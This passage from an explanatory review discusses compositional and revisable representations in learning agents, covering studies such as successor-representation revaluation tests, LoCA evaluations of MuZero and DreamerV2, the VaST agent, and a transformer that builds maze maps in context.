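where h_ij is the strength of the connection. All connections start with a strength of 1, so each label initially has a probability of 1/9. A correct prediction strengthens the two connections that led to it. If one connection from an object reaches a strength of 17 while the other eight stay at 1, its probability rises to 17/25, or 68%.

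After 5 million rounds, the agents made correct predictions at least 90% of the time, and their labels had formed groups of three. In one agent, labels 2, 6 and 7 stood for the three values of one property, and every object was strongly connected to one of them. Ried and colleagues could work out the number of hidden properties from the connections alone, and their results averaged 3.00 across 20 agents.

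One pair of object and experiment was then left out of training. For example, an agent might have hit object 12 but never weighed it. Based on the result of the hit, the agent gives object 12 the label for heavy objects, which it has learned from other heavy objects to associate with a high reading on the scale. It can therefore predict a high reading for object 12. Agents with the middle layer were right 69% of the time on the missing pair, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Agents without it learned the training pairs much faster but could only guess on the missing one, so they were right one third of the time.

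Here the agent clearly reuses a part in a new combination, and the researchers can identify that part. They did help, however, by providing nine labels, exactly the number needed for the three properties. They report that in preliminary tests, fewer labels made abstraction much harder, while extra labels slowed learning only slightly.

Ried and colleagues claim only a moderate degree of compositionality. Even that is generous in one respect, because the agent's labels apply to many objects but only one label is active at a time. The agent can treat an object as heavy in one round and as small in the next, but it never represents the object as both at once.

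### Rules built from other rules

*AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules* (Mathew, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies whether agents that have learned two rules can learn their combination faster. An agent sees nine coloured shapes on a 6×6 board and has to move them into four buckets at the corners. A hidden rule determines which moves are allowed, and the agent loses 1 point for each wrong move.

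The agents were transformers that received the board in one of two formats. The *feature format* has a separate grid for each colour and each shape, so a red square appears as a mark on the "red" grid and another in the same place on the "square" grid. The *object format* lists each object with its colour, shape and position. It therefore supplies the binding between colour and shape, which distinguishes a blue circle and a green triangle from a green circle and a blue triangle.

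Mathew and colleagues measured how many moves an agent made before it started a run of ten correct ones. They divided the median for agents with earlier training by the median for agents that started from scratch. A ratio of 0.5 means earlier training halved the number of moves, while a ratio above 1 means it slowed learning.

One compound rule combined reading order (left to right, then top to bottom) with nearness to the buckets. After training on its two component rules, agents with the object format had a ratio of about 0.2, while most ratios for the feature format stayed close to 1. Another assigned colours to buckets and required the agent to use the buckets in clockwise order. Training on both components gave the object format a ratio of about 0.5. Training on unrelated rules could do considerable harm, with some ratios above 3 for the object format.

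Mathew and colleagues conclude that the object format leads to stronger compositional reuse, but the evidence is mixed. On the rule about colours and clockwise order, agents with the feature format reached a ratio of about 0.13 after training on the colour rule alone, a larger gain than agents with the object format achieved after training on both components. On the rule about reading order, training on several rules that were not components also helped agents with the object format a great deal. Some of the gain may therefore have come from general practice with the board rather than from reusing parts of the rule.

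The agents had further training on each compound rule, so these results show how quickly they learned, but not whether they could apply two familiar rules together without that training. Mathew and colleagues did not examine the agents' activations, so we can't tell whether the faster learners had a reusable representation of "clockwise".

In another experiment, agents with the feature format were trained with objects only on the white squares of a checkerboard. Their error rate was typically 25% to 35%, but it commonly rose to between 55% and 75% when objects could appear anywhere. The agents had never received an object on a black square, so they had no chance to learn what those inputs meant, and the rise does not necessarily show a failure to combine familiar colours with new places. A fairer test of recombination would put red objects only on white squares and blue objects only on black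 ones during training, then swap the colours for testing.

### Maps and sentences

The Sokoban network's plans can combine any of four push directions with any of 64 squares, for 256 combinations. Within this small domain, the network can arrange reusable parts in new ways. Whether its plans are compositional in the way sentences are depends on what the arrangement of those parts means.

A map is a structural representation because distances between its marks stand for distances between places. Shea points out that the structure of such a representation can show only one kind of relation. If a list orders students by test score, for example, the order can't also show which students like each other. Sentences can combine words to express different relations with the same structure, as in "Aisha loves Milly" and "Aisha outscored Milly".

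By this standard, the Sokoban plans are like maps. Neighbouring positions in the network's memory represent neighbouring squares, and the kernels depend on this layout to extend a path. An arrow at a given position can only represent a move from the corresponding square. The network treats two arrows on one square as competing moves, not as the thought "either up or right".

A map may well be a better format than a list of sentences for finding routes. Adding one town to a map settles its distance from every other town, whereas someone using a list would have to state or infer each distance. Being able to represent irrelevant combinations, such as a box loving a wall, would not help a Sokoban agent solve its puzzles.

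Shea connects sentence-like structure with reasoning that uses "and", "or" and "not". He reserves the word "concept" for parts that can combine in this general way, but warns against sharply dividing conceptual from nonconceptual representations, because many mental representations have only some of the features of sentences. The Sokoban network's arrows would satisfy a version of the generality constraint that covers only directions and squares. This limit matters when an agent needs its parts for another purpose. For example, the arrows would not let the agent follow an instruction to leave one box where it is unless another box is already on a target.

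A better map may be enough to fix some failures that seem to require sentences. The Sokoban agent that endlessly swaps two boxes on the same target has arrows for each route but no stable assignment of boxes to targets. A sentence could represent that assignment, but so could a map with a matching label on each box and its target.

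## Revision when the world or the goal changes

A representation with reusable parts should also be easy to revise. If a robot uses a single representation of the hall door for every route through the door, then finding it locked should change all those routes at once. A representation is revisable if it can change with new evidence or goals and those changes affect what the agent does.

### Four things an agent can revise

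| What changes | Example with a robot vacuum cleaner | Possible with fixed weights? |
|---|---|---|
| A plan | The owner asks it to finish at the window instead of the charging dock | Yes, if the agent takes the goal as an input or searches for a route |
| A belief about the present situation | The sofa now stands by the door | Yes, if the agent can see the sofa or has a memory |
| A belief about how the world works | The wheels jam on the new rug | Only if the agent keeps such facts in a memory or a table that it can update |
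| A category | Only shaggy rugs jam the wheels, so "rug" has to be split in two | Usually not |

When researchers added a wall across the Sokoban agent's route, the agent changed its plan without any change to its weights. Splitting a category is harder because the robot has to re-sort its past experiences with rugs before it can use them.

Training can also change too much. A good revision changes whatever depends on the new fact and leaves the rest alone, but a network uses the same weights in many situations, so practice on the rug may alter what the robot does on a bare floor. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) describes two opposite failures: catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning damages useful abilities, and loss of plasticity, in which earlier learning gradually makes the network less able to learn anything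 new.

### A test with two paths

Psychologists have long studied revision in rats. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food less attractive, for example by letting the rat eat its fill. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) reports that rats tend to press less if their training was moderate but keep pressing if it was extensive. The usual explanation is that moderately trained rats act on a model of what the lever does, while extensively trained rats act out of habit.

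In 2017, Momennejad and colleagues used a more revealing design with people. In simplified form, there are six rooms and two paths:

```
A → C → E  ($10)
B → D → F  ($1)
```

The learner first experiences both paths and comes to prefer A. It then starts only from C and D, so it sees just the last stage of each path, which has changed. Either the rewards have swapped, so that E pays $1 and F pays $10, or the paths have swapped, so that C leads to F and D leads to E. Finally, the learner chooses between A and B. B is now the right answer in both cases, but the learner hasn't started from A or B since the change.

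Suppose the discount factor is 0.9. Before the change, A is worth 0.9 × $10 = $9 and B is worth 0.9 × $1 = $0.90.

A model-free learner stores those two values. In the second stage it corrects its values for C and D. It would correct the value of A only after moving from A to C, which it never does in this stage, so it still chooses A.

A model-based learner updates its record of the paths or the rewards, whichever have changed, then works through both routes again and chooses B.

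The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, lies between the two. It stores how often the agent can expect to visit each room x after starting in s, with later visits counting for less:

M(s, x) = E[ I(s₁ = x) + γ I(s₂ = x) + γ² I(s₃ = x) + … ]

Here s₁ is the next room, s₂ the one after that, and I is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The learner stores the reward R(x) of each room separately and combines the two when it needs a value:

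V(s) = Σ_x M(s, x) · R(x)

For room A, M is 1 for C, 0.9 for E and 0 for everything else. When the rewards swap, the learner updates R, and the value of A falls to 0.9 × $1 = $0.90. When the paths swap, it learns that C now leads to F, but its M for A is still 0.9 for E, so it values A at $9 and chooses wrongly.

| Learner | After the rewards swap | After the paths swap |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | A $9, B $0.90 (wrong) | A $9, B $0.90 (wrong) |
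| Successor representation | A $0.90, B $9 (right) | A $9, B $0.90 (wrong) |
| Model-based | A $0.90, B $9 (right) | A $0.90, B $9 (right) |

The successor representation fails because it stores the same fact in several places. The fact that C leads to E affects the expectations for C, A and any other room with a route to C, so the learner would have to correct all of them if this changed.

The learner's expectations also depend on how the agent usually behaves. If the agent has learned to avoid a room and expects to visit it only 0.01 times from the starting point, a new reward of $50 there adds 50 cents to the starting point's value. So the learner can fail even when only a reward has changed. Researchers call this case policy revaluation.

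Simulated agents in mazes follow the same pattern. *Neuro-Nav* (Juliani, Barnett and colleagues, 2022) compared simple agents that store their values in tables. Agents with a successor representation and model-based agents both adapted when the goal moved after 75 episodes, but only the model-based agents adapted when the layout changed after 50 episodes.

But in an ordinary maze, an agent first has to find out that something has changed. In *Temporally Extended Successor Representations*, Sargent, Barry and colleagues (2022) moved the reward after 10,000 episodes. Their model-free agents kept walking to the old location for a long time, so they were unlikely to find the new one. Slow adaptation can therefore result from poor exploration as well as poor revision. The revaluation test avoids this problem by showing the learner the change.

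### What people do

Carvalho and colleagues report that people in the 2017 study adapted to both changes, but did significantly better with swapped rewards than with swapped paths. A purely model-based learner would do equally well at both. In a version where people chose their own route, they also did worse at policy revaluation than at ordinary reward changes. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people combine a model with a successor representation.

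Juliani and colleagues found that a successor representation combined with replay, in which the agent keeps learning from stored experiences, matched the pattern of human choices as well as one combined with a model did. We therefore can't determine what a learner stores from its choices alone.

A larger study has since complicated the earlier findings. In *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026) tested 520 people online in an environment with ten states and four paths. For each type of change, people first made 24 trips from the start. They then made nine trips from later states, where they could see what had changed, and finally five test trips from the start without feedback.

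Most of the 130 low-risk drinkers who searched for cash in a virtual apartment adapted when the rewards changed, including in the policy revaluation condition, which an agent using a successor representation should fail. When the paths changed, the drinkers switched routes no more often than people did by mistake in a control condition that required no switch.

Musial and colleagues consider two explanations. People might have a model but learn about rewards faster than about paths, or they might have a successor representation based on random behaviour instead of their own. Someone who imagines turning at random at two forks in a row gives each of the four paths a probability of 1/4, so a new reward affects their estimates even if it is on a path they never take. The researchers favour the second explanation, combined with some model-free learning, but acknowledge that their data can't clearly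 separate the two. Response times support the second explanation. Recalculating a route should take extra time, but people answered faster when the paths had changed (529 milliseconds on average) than when a reward had (576).

People can do better when a path is blocked. In *The detour problem in a stochastic environment*, Fakhari, Khodadadi and Busemeyer (2017) had people travel across a 4×7 grid with hidden obstacles and penalties. After people had made 120 practice trips between random places, the researchers blocked the best path on about a third of the test trips. In the first experiment, people who ran into the block had to choose between a short path worth 38.8 points on average and a longer one worth 48. People were able to revise their plans, and of the 12 models compared, model-based learning explained the detours best.

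Differences between the tasks may explain the results. People in the grid found the block on their way to the goal and chose a detour from where they stood. People in the apartment had to connect a change they had seen in later rooms with a choice at the start, and they had also practised fewer routes.

The people in the apartment surely had a concept of a room, but their first choice still didn't reflect a change in how the rooms were connected. So one failed revaluation test is weak evidence that an agent, such as a neural network, lacks concepts.

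### Deep agents after a local change

Researchers have adapted the revaluation test to deep reinforcement learning and call it LoCA, for local change adaptation. The environment has two goals. After normal training, the experimenters change the reward at one goal, train the agent only near that goal, and then test the agent from elsewhere. A good model-based agent should need only this local experience to choose correctly from anywhere.

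*The LoCA Regret* (2020) tested MuZero on a simple task in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. MuZero adapted much better than a model-free learner but fell well short of ideal model-based behaviour. The paper suggests that a model shaped by the agent's own behaviour helps the agent learn a single task but makes it worse at adapting. This fits the later finding that MuZero's model is less accurate for actions the agent rarely takes.

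*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) applied the test to DreamerV2, an earlier version of DreamerV3, and to a related agent called PlaNet. Each controlled a jointed arm using camera images. After each stage of training, the researchers also mapped the reward that the agent's learned model predicted for each position of the arm. When the arm goes to the wrong target, this map can show whether the agent failed to learn the new reward, in which case the map still has the old one, or learned it but did not use it.

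Part of the difficulty comes from the replay buffer, a store of past experience that these agents train on repeatedly. If the buffer keeps everything, the agent keeps training on the outdated reward. If it discards the oldest experiences first, long training near one goal pushes out all the agent's experience of the rest of the environment. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) proposes discarding old experiences only near places the agent has just revisited. The paper examines the agent's behaviour and also compares PlaNet's reward maps, which show part of its internal model, with and without this change.

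### A single trip through a shortcut

*Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Variational State Tabulation* (Corneil, Gerstner and Brea, 2018) introduces an agent called VaST, which stores what it learns about the world in a table outside its network. The network turns each camera image into a code of, for example, 32 binary digits, and images with the same code count as the same state. The table records where each action led from each state and what reward followed. A separate planner continually recalculates the value of each action from the table.

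The researchers trained VaST for 400,000 steps in a three-dimensional maze with a reward, a penalty and a dead end. They then added a teleporter at the dead end that led to a place near the reward. To show the agent this change, they forced it to make one trip from the start through the teleporter. The trip took 58 steps if it ended at the reward and 72 if it ended at the penalty.

VaST began to use the teleporter regularly about 20,000 steps, or 160 episodes, later. Without the forced trip, only two of five agents discovered the teleporter. VaST also adapted better than the other agents in the comparison.

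Twenty thousand steps is only 5% of the original training, but it is a long time for a planner that performs about 6,000 updates per second. One possible reason for the delay is that the agent rarely sees exactly the same image twice. A single trip records the teleporter from only a few positions and angles, and the network may give other views of the same place different codes.

The trip that ended at the penalty is more informative, because the agent still learned to use the teleporter and then turn towards the reward. If it had credited every step with the final outcome, it would have learned to avoid the teleporter, so it must have distinguished where the teleporter leads from how that trip ended.

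In a simpler T-shaped maze, Corneil and colleagues tracked the agent's states after one new experience. VaST had learned to run from the left arm to a reward at the bottom of the stem while an invisible wall blocked the right arm. It then made one 20-step trip from the right arm into the stem, without reaching the reward. The network assigned new codes to the unfamiliar views in the right arm and reused its existing codes for views in the stem. The planner could then calculate values for the right arm from those for the stem, without any change to the network's weights.

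VaST can also change how it categorizes images. Suppose its table records that A led to B and B led to C, and with further training the network learns to assign the code D to the images it had coded as B. The program then automatically replaces the transitions from A to B and from B to C with transitions from A to D and from D to C, and recalculates the values.

VaST revises well because its designers supplied the table, the planner and the rule for correcting entries. VaST itself learned which images belong together. It shows that an agent can revise well if it stores each transition once, but not that ordinary training leads a network to store transitions this way.

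### New mazes without new training

A network can also learn about a new environment while its weights stay fixed, if training has taught it to use its memory that way. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) examined a three-layer transformer of this kind. For each maze, it received a list of steps from another agent's exploration, each recording a place, an action, the next place and any reward. The list ended with the transformer's current place, and the transformer had to output the best action from there. During training, its output was compared with the correct action.

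One group of mazes consisted of open 5×5 grids. Each square appeared to the transformer as a list of ten random numbers, and the test grids used new numbers and new reward locations. After seeing the reward once, the transformer could usually find it almost as efficiently as possible. When the exploration had taken a roundabout path, the transformer found a shortcut in more than 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random choices.

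The transformer's activations for the 25 squares had no spatial order with only one step in memory, but with 250 steps they were arranged much like the grid, most clearly in the second layer. This happened whether or not the exploration had found a reward. The same square also came to have similar activations in different grids, although its input numbers were different. Neighbouring squares had correlated input numbers, which hinted at the layout, but Fang and Rajan got much the same results without these correlations.

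They propose that the transformer solves the grids in three steps:

1. It combines remembered steps between neighbouring squares into a common set of coordinates.
2. In the second layer, it compares the coordinates of its own square and the goal to find the direction of the goal.
3. It chooses the action that goes most nearly in that direction.

By the second layer, linear probes could decode both the coordinates and the direction. Blocking that layer's attention to memories near the current square or the goal made the transformer's choices worse, while doing the same in the other two layers had little effect.

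The transformer needed a different method for mazes shaped like branching trees, where straight-line direction is useless. In all but six of the test maze's 127 places, the best action was to go back towards the root or, at the goal, to stay put. The six exceptions lay on the path from the root to the reward. The transformer marked memories on this path, starting near the reward and working outwards. At a place with a marked memory, it used that memory to choose a branch. Everywhere else, it headed for the root. In the last layer, it could choose correctly while attending only to memories of its current place.

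Fang and Rajan conclude that the transformer is neither model-free nor model-based. A model-free learner should have a value for every place, but in the tree mazes probes could read values reliably only within two or three steps of the reward. In the grids, the values they read matched straight-line distance better than the number of moves. A model-based learner should recall the places between itself and the goal when it decides, but blocking attention to the memories of those places did not hurt performance.

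The case against model-free learning is good, but the one against model-based learning depends on when planning has to happen. VaST counts as model-based even though its planner works in the background and the agent only looks up the results. The transformer seems to do something similar in the tree mazes, since it joins remembered steps into a path before using them to choose an action. Its method for open grids is less like textbook planning. It relies on direction, so it would fail if a wall stood in the way.

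All the training grids had the same shape, so the weights could already contain the layout. The transformer only had to work out which list of numbers belonged to which square and where the reward was. In the terms of the table of revisions, it was forming beliefs more about its present situation than about how the world works. It had to work out more in the tree mazes, because their branching varied during training.

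The reward and layout also stayed the same within each maze, so the experiment shows how a network builds a map but not how it corrects one. If the reward moved halfway through, the memory would contain two conflicting locations, and the transformer would need to prioritize the later one, which its training never required.

### Changing one fact and following its consequences

The strongest test of revision would be to find the agent's internal representation of a single fact, such as whether a door is open, and change it without changing the weights or the current observation. Researchers would then check all the behaviour that depends on the fact, and some behaviour that doesn't.

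Suppose five rooms form a ring, with a door between each room and the next. There are 20 combinations of a starting room and a different goal room. If the door between rooms 1 and 2 closes, the best first move changes in exactly six of them:

- between rooms 1 and 2, in both directions
- between rooms 1 and 3, in both directions
- between rooms 2 and 5, in both directions

An agent that represents the door once and uses that representation everywhere should change those six moves and keep the other 14. If it changes only the move from room 1 to room 2, the researchers have probably edited a route. If it changes all 20, they have probably disrupted the network. A copy of the agent that sees the closed door makes a useful comparison, because even an agent with a good representation of the door may plan badly.

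Nobody seems to have run the full test on a trained agent, but several experiments cover parts of it. The Othello interventions tested all the immediate consequences of changing one disc, but the network had no goals. In Sokoban, redrawing one arrow could redirect an entire route, but the arrow was part of the agent's plan, not a fact about the level. The inductive bias probe tests many consequences of a new fact, but the model learns that fact through training.

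The most recent work leaves this gap open. Musial and colleagues changed both rewards and paths, but they studied people and inferred their strategies from choices and response times. Meinert and colleagues list ten properties that a lifelong learner should have, including continual revision of a world model, and propose a game for testing many of them together. They know of no published evaluation in which one agent shows all ten.

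Fang and Rajan's transformer would be convenient for a small version of this test because probes can already decode the goal's direction from its activations. Researchers could edit the activations to encode a different goal square, then check which action the transformer chooses from each of the other 24 squares. If every action led toward the new goal, the transformer would be using the same representation of the goal from every starting square.
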